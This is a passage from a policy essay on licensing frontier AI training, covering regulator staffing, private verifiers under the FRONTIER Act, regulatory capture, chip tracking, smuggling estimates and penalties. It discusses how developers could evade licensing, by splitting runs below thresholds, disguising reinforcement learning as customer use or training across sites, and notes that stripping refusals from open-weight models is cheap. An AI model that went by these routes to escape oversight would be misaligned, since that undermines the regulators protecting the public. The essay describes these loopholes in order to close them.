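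If a short screening stage cut the number of full reviews to ten, those reviews would take 25 staff-years. An institute of AISI's size could manage that, though it would have to give up some of its research.

Those specialists would be hard to hire. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000. The leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Congress lets the main banking regulators set their own pay scales, and an AI regulator would need the same freedom. Even then, it couldn't match what the companies pay, so it would rely on people who cared about the work or wanted a few years of public service.

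Some staff would need security clearance, because they would learn how to defeat a model's safeguards and might see intelligence about attempts to steal it. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months, and foreign citizens, who include many leading AI researchers, normally cannot get one. A sensible regulator would limit classified work to a small group so that other staff could start sooner.

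The regulator would also need a legal right to test saved copies of a model during training. If it copied the parameters to its own computers, they could be stolen from there as well as from the developer. It would be safer to run the tests in the developer's data centre, on chips the developer must set aside, with the regulator's staff controlling the software.

Voluntary access is a poor substitute, since a company can withdraw it when the results become awkward.

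In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that Congress would fund such a regulator. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. It has lacked money and uses outdated computer systems, even though the controls have had support from both parties. His warning is a good one, but a levy on licensed developers could avoid the problem. A regulator with 300 staff at $400,000 each and $80 million for computing would cost $200 million a year. If the developers together spent $50 billion a year on research and development, a levy of 0.4% of that spending would cover it. The statute should fix the rate and send the money straight to the regulator, so that neither Congress nor the companies could bargain over it each year.

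### Should the testing institute also be the regulator?

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to turn AISI into the licensing authority. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval where they did not significantly increase its abilities.

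An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it.

The compute licence would swamp AISI. With chips like those in the earlier examples, about 100 would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second. At full speed, that cluster would need more than three years to complete the smallest run that requires a training licence:

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds

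AISI would therefore spend much of its time on universities and ordinary businesses. President Biden's executive order used a threshold a thousand times higher.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, agrees with ControlAI that AISI should have a basis in statute but opposes giving it regulatory powers. The main reason given is that companies may be less open with an institute that can punish them. The paper recommends an independent technical body that develops tests and standards and helps others to assess companies. It suggests copying the National Data Guardian, which has statutory independence and issues guidance on health data but leaves enforcement to another office.

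The argument about trust has some merit, because an engineer will describe a near miss more freely to a researcher than to someone deciding whether to revoke her employer's licence. But the argument was stronger in 2024, when AISI depended on companies' goodwill to see any model at all. If the law gave it a right of access, companies could not shut it out, although they could still be unhelpful.

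Two separate bodies would also compete for the same few specialists. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. It notes that the government had given existing regulators only £10 million to develop their AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI by the end of the decade. A licensing body without its own experts would approve whatever AISI recommended.

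The HFEA offers a workable compromise. Its inspectors and outside reviewers gather the evidence, and a committee decides. AISI could likewise test models under a statutory right of access and report to a small, separate licensing board. AISI would have to disclose its test results and any serious danger, but could keep confidential what staff told it about minor mistakes.

In the United States, the FTC is an unlikely alternative. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that the agency should not oversee AI as a whole (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

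### Private verifiers

Ball would leave most of the work to private organisations. Under his plan, a government commission would license several of them, each with its own standards and methods. The commission's members would include the heads of federal science bodies and outside experts chosen by Congress and the president. A developer could choose one of the private organisations and, by passing its yearly audit, gain protection from most lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused the developer's models. The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

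Ball argues that a single regulator is a monopoly, and that competing regulators would find cheaper and better ways to check AI, partly by using AI themselves. They might well innovate faster than a government office. But developers could decline to join his plan, so it cannot replace a licence to train.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers of frontier models to hire a private independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess their safety frameworks and how well they control catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

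To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Once hired, the IVO could see unredacted records and question the developer's staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the conclusions first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

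Only the verifier needs a licence in this scheme. A developer could keep training after a bad report unless the Secretary or a court stopped it. A licensing statute could go further by requiring a favourable report before each hold point and giving a public official the final decision.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, says the bill lets competing verifiers improve their methods and lets the government remove verifiers whose work fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also praises the use of outside expertise. Ball held fellowships at both organisations when he wrote his paper, so their support is not entirely independent of his. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked the bill's June draft, with complaints about "aggressive" audits.

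### Who pays the verifier

The FRONTIER Act requires each developer to retain its own IVO, so the developer would probably choose and pay the organisation that judges it. For a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, the bill forbids both payments that depend on the result and financial interests between the auditor and the developer. It leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Those rules could stop an obvious bribe, but an IVO would still know that a strict report might lose it the next contract.

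Credit ratings suggest that more competition could make verifiers more lenient. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. A 2011 study by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that the two established agencies gave more generous ratings as a third large agency, Fitch, won more of the American market, and that their ratings became worse at predicting default. The comparison is imperfect, because a bond issuer can buy several ratings and show investors the best.

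Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

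An AI statute should copy this arrangement. The government would assign each developer a verifier, pay the verifier from the levy and replace it every few years. Judging a safety case is harder than measuring smoke, so the improvement might be smaller for AI. Verifiers could still compete, because the regulator could give more work to those whose findings held up when somebody else repeated the tests. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order such repeat assessments.

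### Preventing a race to the weakest standard

Ball thinks developers might choose the most lenient verifier. He proposes that if the commission revokes a verifier's licence for serious negligence, every developer that verifier certified should lose its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

But officials may be afraid to revoke a verifier's licence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, which left four large firms to audit most big American companies. When prosecutors investigated one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled without a trial, partly because they feared losing another firm. If three verifiers served nine frontier developers, revoking one licence would disrupt a third of the industry.

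The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence for listed failings, which include losing its independence, using obsolete methods and verifying models that turn out to have inadequate protection. In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception encourages verifiers to criticise honestly, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

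The bill largely removes the threat of lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed, people could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some such protection, few organisations could afford to take the work. But it leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty, and disasters are too rare to expose many bad verifiers. If lax checking led to a 2% chance of a disaster each year, a lax verifier would still have a good chance of going five years without one:

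0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

The regulator therefore has to find verifiers' poor work before a disaster exposes it, by repeating their tests and giving them models with deliberately planted faults. It should also have milder penalties than revocation, including fines and a ban on new clients. If it revokes a verifier's licence, the developers who used that verifier should have a short period to find another, and should not start any new large training run until they have one.

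### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, does not require bribery. Ball explains that officials who lack a company's technical knowledge find it hard not to defer to the company, and this is likely in AI, where companies know far more about their models than anybody else. Capture can happen even in an agency with long experience, as when FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists on some safety questions.

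On 15 September 2026, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a narrow waiver to let rivals discuss slowing down. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

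Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a few large firms writing rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those firms, so he has an interest too. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the companies could already discuss safety without a waiver, and several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows some cooperation. If they are right, there is little reason to combine a licensing law with a broad antitrust exemption.

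Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still protect the public. The important question is how much the rule would hinder new competitors. Ferguson had said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the larger risks lay in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The cost of all three already excludes most companies from the frontier.

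Calder's 93-day run would cost about $446 million in chip time. An application that cost $20 million to prepare would add less than 5% to that, but it would double the cost of a $20 million run. A high threshold therefore keeps the direct cost of licensing small for the firms it covers. A six-month delay could hurt a start-up more than an established company, because the start-up may run out of money while the established company can live on its existing products.

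### Evidence from other industries

Regulators were worst at protecting existing companies from competition when they could refuse a newcomer on the grounds that the market did not need one. Between 1950 and 1974 America's Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic airlines, and approved none. For decades a new interstate trucking company also had to show a public need for its service, and existing companies could object. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, the number of licensed trucking companies more than doubled within ten years.

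Both regimes controlled competition, either alongside safety or instead of it. An AI regulator should have no power to consider whether the country needs another developer, and competitors should have no right to oppose an application on commercial grounds.

Rules with a better purpose can still favour large firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that, soon after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to keep Google, the largest supplier. Part of the effect later faded. The initial shift resembles the early pattern in American drug regulation, where smaller companies lost ground after 1962.

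Capture is also more likely where one body has to both promote and regulate an industry. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for that reason, and created the NRC to handle safety. Japan left its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. These cases count against ControlAI's plan to place the new regulator under Britain's science and technology department, which also wants the AI industry to grow.

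Ball adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who may all lose work to AI, also have something to gain. A single regulator would give them one convenient place to lobby for delays. He argues that elected politicians should settle those conflicts. A narrow statute would help a good deal. If the regulator could refuse a licence only because of specified catastrophic risks, a lawyers' association would gain little by complaining to it about lost work.

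### Safeguards against capture

A ban on moving between the regulator and the companies is an obvious safeguard, but a strict ban would make hiring harder. For private verifiers, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who have worked in the industry. The same rules would suit a public regulator. Australia already bars some people who recently worked for gene-technology companies from becoming the regulator of that industry.

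The prospect of an industry job does not always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. It would probably be enough to make most of the AI licensing body's staff wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed, and to make board members wait longer.

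Openness would do more, though the regulator would have to withhold details that would help an attacker. It could publish its reasons, its votes and its meetings with companies. It should also appoint a public advocate, with security clearance and their own technical advisers, to argue against applications. If AI law limited appeals to applicants and licence holders, as the HFEA's rules largely do, all the pressure from appeals would come from developers that wanted approval. The advocate should therefore be able to appeal against a licence as well.

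Small developers need different help, which could include lower fees, free use of the regulator's testing tools and decisions by the same deadline as the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether verifiers were independent and whether new ones could enter the market. A licensing law should require them to report on developers too.

### Who should judge how much risk is acceptable

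Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, but they have no special authority to say whether the benefits justify taking that chance. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has a majority of lay members to decide this kind of question.

The FRONTIER Act would hand much of this judgement to private verifiers. It defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but had a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. On that basis the expected loss would be

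0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

A verifier that compared only the two totals would find the protection adequate. Many people would object, especially because the developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit while everyone shared the danger. The bill neither requires nor rules out this exact calculation.

The NRC has tried to set a limit in advance. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Engineers can design to such a figure, although the public had only a modest part in choosing it. Australia separates the roles more clearly. Its ministers can issue binding principles on ethical matters, and the regulator then assesses the risks to health and the environment.

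The legislature should set the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe and say which benefits the licensing board may weigh against risks below that limit. It could first ask a citizens' panel to consider the choices, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics did for the fourteen-day rule on embryo research. The board would still have to decide what to do when experts disagreed about the odds, or when a company offered a great benefit to some people at a small risk to everyone. It should have a lay majority for those decisions, with enough technical members to explain the evidence. It should not be allowed to approve a run if its own specialists say they cannot estimate the risk.

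## Finding unlicensed training and enforcing licence conditions

A licensing law works only if the regulator can find people who ignore it. The HFEA seldom has to search, because embryo research takes place in a small number of known laboratories and depends on eggs and embryos from clinics that the HFEA also licenses. The largest AI training runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a regulator could find those runs by tracking the chips.

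### Why the largest runs are hard to hide

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that rules for frontier training would concern only five to ten very large companies. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so nobody would have to register laptops or phones.

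Suppose a company wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in 100 days on H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the company needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts. The electricity company would certainly notice, though it might mistake the site for a large factory. Calder, the fictional developer from earlier sections, wants to use 100,000 chips and could hardly keep them secret.

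However, the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The 29,000 chips in the example are less than 0.2% of that. A regulator that lost track of only a tiny fraction of the world's chips could miss a run at California's threshold, so tracking is much better at finding runs of Calder's size.

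### Tracking chips and the work they do

The regulator would begin with a register of chips. Each chip would get a unique number at the factory, and its holder would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, which would give sellers a reason to investigate their buyers.

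Inspectors could test the register with random checks. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of the chips at a site, the chance that 60 checks would find at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so a small team could audit a very large data centre. But random checks don't help regulators find sites they don't know about.

A trusted computer could also check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded question and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 8 milliseconds must be less than 800 kilometres away. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds to the delay, which is far easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield gives. The test fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another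 machine.

Cloud providers would report who was using the chips. Under ControlAI's proposed compute licence, they would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. In Avin's flow chart, they would also turn away any developer on a sanctions list. The checks have to cover the customer's owners, because a banned developer could rent chips through a subsidiary.

Auditors could then compare the computation a developer declared with what its chips could have done. Calder has declared a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 93 days on 100,000 chips. Suppose the building holds 130,000 chips and the power records show that all of them were busy. The other 30,000 could have performed

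30,000 × (5 × 10¹⁴) × (8 × 10⁶ seconds) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough for an undeclared run above the Californian threshold. Calder might say those chips were serving customers, and the auditors would need its records to check. Even with honest records, a 10% uncertainty in the building's total would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for five runs at the European threshold.

Pre-training is easier to distinguish from running a model for customers, because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning looks more like ordinary use, since the model spends much of the time producing answers for a program to score. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 reinforcement-learning run, the machines producing answers used four times as much computation as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. A developer could therefore disguise part of the riskiest stage of training as ordinary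 customer use.

A stronger check would require Calder to save copies of the parameters at regular intervals, with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would pick one interval, repeat the training, and see whether the parameters came out nearly the same. Repeating 1% of Calder's run would cost about $4.5 million. A match would show that the declared run was genuine, but not that Calder had done no other training.

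### Inspectors and informants inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works full time at the developer's offices. Similarly, the NRC keeps resident inspectors at each operating American nuclear plant. At Calder, an evaluator could see the list of jobs running on the chips and read incident reports as engineers wrote them. She would also notice changes that no meter records, such as a team quietly giving a model access to the internet.

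She might also come to see things as her colleagues did. As with private verifiers, the regulator should pay her and move her to another company after a few years. It should also let her report a danger without Calder's approval. She would learn valuable secrets, so the law would have to punish leaks while leaving her free to tell the regulator anything. One person could not review thousands of experiments a day, so Calder's systems would have to flag large jobs automatically.

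Employees can reveal work that the company hides from an evaluator. If 100 people know about an unlicensed run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance is 10%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic in a company where many employees own shares and believe in the project.

Legally protecting informants from dismissal helps, and California's SB 53 already does this for some AI employees. A licensing law should extend that protection to contractors and to staff in foreign offices. It could also let the regulator pay for tips that lead to large penalties, as American financial regulators do, because a researcher who reports her employer may be giving up shares worth millions of dollars. Informants will be most useful against large companies and least useful against small groups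 whose members agree on what they are doing.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well governments can track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

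Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, allowed for false allegations, and assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a central value of 25%. That gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

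The assumed detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is little better than an educated guess. Estimates by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's, but all three rely on some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware in China, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips.

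By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips could carry out more than twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once if their owners gathered them into large clusters. Many are probably scattered among small buyers, but prosecutors have alleged that some shipments were very large, including $510 million of servers that employees of the manufacturer Super Micro routed to China.

GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that the smugglers in that case allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia requires in-person checks on buyers of its high-end servers, but the companies often left these checks to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. An AI regulator should send its own inspectors, who should make the chips perform a calculation instead of just counting boxes.

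Enforcing a licensing regime would need far more people than export enforcement has had. A member of Congress told a hearing that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only 11 officers checking how buyers abroad used American goods, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. The bureau collected about $278 million in penalties and related payments in the 2025 financial year and received about $191 million in funding, so adding officers might cost the government little.

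Investigations can also stall. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, blacklisted Megaspeed only in November 2026. Calder could complete three runs in a year, so a regulator needs the power to stop suspicious training before proving its case.

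### Training spread over several sites

A developer can divide one training run among several data centres. This is difficult because the chips normally have to exchange results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way if each site had a home internet connection. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts communication about 500-fold.

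Spreading training across sites makes it less efficient. Training the same model on eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much computation, and on 10,000 sites it might take six times as much. Someone avoiding a data-centre licence could easily manage the 1.5-fold increase, but not the sixfold one.

Large companies have legitimate reasons to spread their training across distant data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for doing this that copes better with hardware failures. A regulator that licenses the company and can inspect all its sites can still see the whole training run. But spreading out the run would defeat a law that measured each building separately, so the threshold should apply to linked data centres together.

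Volunteers on the internet are harder to regulate, but their runs are still small. In March 2026 Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, described Covenant 72B, a model that about twenty participants trained over the internet with eight advanced chips each. Its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens imply

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the European threshold. Clark thought the model would have seemed good in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports distributed training of a model with about 100 billion parameters, but this is the developer's own claim, and the amount of computation used can't be determined from the model's size alone.

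Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would grow from the size of Covenant 72B to more than 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years. But Covenant 72B was no larger than the biggest runs Epoch AI had counted in December 2025, so the growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI expects such runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade because volunteers have too few chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, a medical research project that borrowed the public's computers, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

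Training projects that recruit strangers to contribute computation are hard to keep secret, so the regulator would usually know about them. Stopping them would be difficult, because the participants may live in many countries and each may do too little computation to need a licence. The law could make the organiser responsible for the whole run, but this would work only if the organiser lived somewhere the law applied.

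### Runs below the threshold and published models

Calder could avoid a licence by doing four runs of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each on a different subject, and then merging the results. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. An AI statute could similarly add together related runs over twelve months and make it an offence to divide them to escape licensing. The lower notification threshold suggested earlier would help the regulator detect split runs.

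Other developers can stay below the threshold without trying to evade it. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, as 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. The model scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150, and the margins of error overlap.

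Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It varies by task and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on those tests. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that newer open-weight models could do many of the programming tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

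A lag of four to eight months limits what national licensing can achieve. If a regulator forbade Calder to release a model that was good at hacking, someone might publish an equally capable one before the end of the year. The delay would still help if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses Calder's model had found. The regulator should plan for that work whenever it restricts a model.

Once a model's parameters are public, tracking large clusters is little help in catching people who modify it. Retraining Kimi K2.5 with a tenth of its original computation would take 1,000 H100s about 17 days, and removing its refusals to help with harmful requests would take much less computation. The regulator's last practical chance to prevent such changes is when it decides whether the developer may release the model.

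Theft has the same result as publication. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied in a little over two hours at a gigabit a second. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. A licence could limit how fast data may leave the part of the network that holds the parameters. At 10 megabits a second, copying the model would take nine days, which would give staff a chance to notice. An inspector could easily test the limit, but the limit wouldn't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building.

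### Choosing the penalty

The HFEA's lack of fines has already shown that a regulator needs more than one penalty. Each has a different use in AI.

| Penalty | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of individuals | Deliberate unlicensed training, or lying to the regulator | It is slow, and prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody knew |
| Fine on the company | Late reports, poor records and missed tests | A rich developer may treat a small fine as a business expense |
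| Order to stop a run | Immediate danger, or a serious breach that the developer can correct | Copies of the parameters survive |
| Loss of the company's licence | Repeated or very serious breaches | It is too drastic for the threat to be believable after a minor breach |
| Deletion of a model | A model too dangerous to keep | Nobody can prove that every copy has gone |

The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which would pay for about five hours of Calder's chips. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, more than the $446 million Calder would spend on chips for its run. A fine based on turnover is therefore a much better deterrent, though it would need a minimum amount to deter start-ups with little revenue.

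A fine also has to allow for offenders who escape detection. It deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the offence

If the detection rate for chip smuggling is 25%, Epoch AI's central estimate, a fine has to be more than four times the gain to deter smugglers. David Peters, the official in charge of American export enforcement, told the congressional hearing that penalties could begin at four times the value of an illegal sale. That would be enough at a 25% detection rate, because a smuggler's profit is smaller than the value of the sale, but it might not be at 10%. A sufficient fine would also be hard to calculate for AI training, because a developer that believed it was about to overtake all its rivals might regard the gain as almost unlimited.

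Executives may fear prison more than a fine that their shareholders pay. Britain's 1990 Act allows two years in prison for unlicensed embryo research, and Avin would make training a very high-risk model a serious crime. He also wrote that no state had started to develop the ability to find and prosecute unlicensed runs. The harshest sentences should be for people who knowingly train without a licence or deceive the regulator, because an engineer who fears prison for an honest mistake has a strong reason not to report it.

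The fastest remedy is an order to stop, which should go to the data centre's operator as well as the developer so that either can halt the run. The regulator could then have the saved parameters encrypted with two keys, one held by the company and one by the regulator. Encryption is more practical than ControlAI's proposal to delete an offender's systems, and it can be reversed if the regulator was wrong, but it would still depend on finding all the copies.

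Belfield suggests building control into the chips. They might need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working, or approval from several parties before a large run could start. This would make orders easier to enforce, but it would also give hackers or a hostile government a single point from which to shut down many computers. Engineers would have to solve that problem before any regulator relied on the feature, and replacing the chips already in use would take years.

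### Models trained in other countries

Unlike embryo research, AI training can endanger people at home even when it is done abroad. A licensing regime for AI therefore has to prevent both domestic companies from moving their training to another country and foreign companies from building what the law forbids at home.

Companies that move their training abroad are easier to deal with. The law can require a licence from any company with its headquarters or ultimate owner in the country, wherever it rents its chips. The United States used a similar test for Chinese companies in November 2026. The new rule requires an American licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The computing power of linked data centres is added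 together. Chips already abroad can also become subject to the rule if their use changes.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used earlier, 750 chips would take more than a year to complete 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would cover any quick frontier run. Its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. A licensing statute should cover rented computing explicitly.

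To cover foreign developers, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set standards for national regulation of frontier AI and check whether countries met them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that had passed. A country that failed could regain access by improving its rules.

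Belfield mainly argues that the agreement would need few founding members, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't buy one large stock and then ignore the rules. The agreement would give countries that import chips a reason to regulate AI, and would discourage them from using lax laws to attract developers.

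Belfield accepted that the agreement would encourage smuggling, but wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the existing trade fairly small. Epoch AI's later estimate makes that hard to maintain. By the same estimate, about two-thirds of China's AI computing came from legal imports or its own factories, so stopping all smuggling would still have left it with most of its AI computing. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, where many of the best open-weight models are developed.

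The United States would also struggle to enforce standards that it does not meet. It has no federal licence for training, so an honest agency would refuse to certify the country. Its export policy has also been erratic. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments. Importing countries would reasonably wonder whether certification depended on their safety rules or on American trade policy.

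Certifying individual data centres would be a better start than certifying countries. A data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could buy advanced chips if it joined the register, checked its customers, reported large runs and admitted inspectors. Its government would not have to pass a full licensing law or accept a judgement on the whole country. This could also begin sooner than certifying countries, since the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree its model for nuclear inspections. Certification would make it much harder for developers to avoid a licence by training in those countries, but it would have little effect on Chinese developers using Chinese chips, and none on models that anyone can already download.

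## Keeping the rules current as the technology changes

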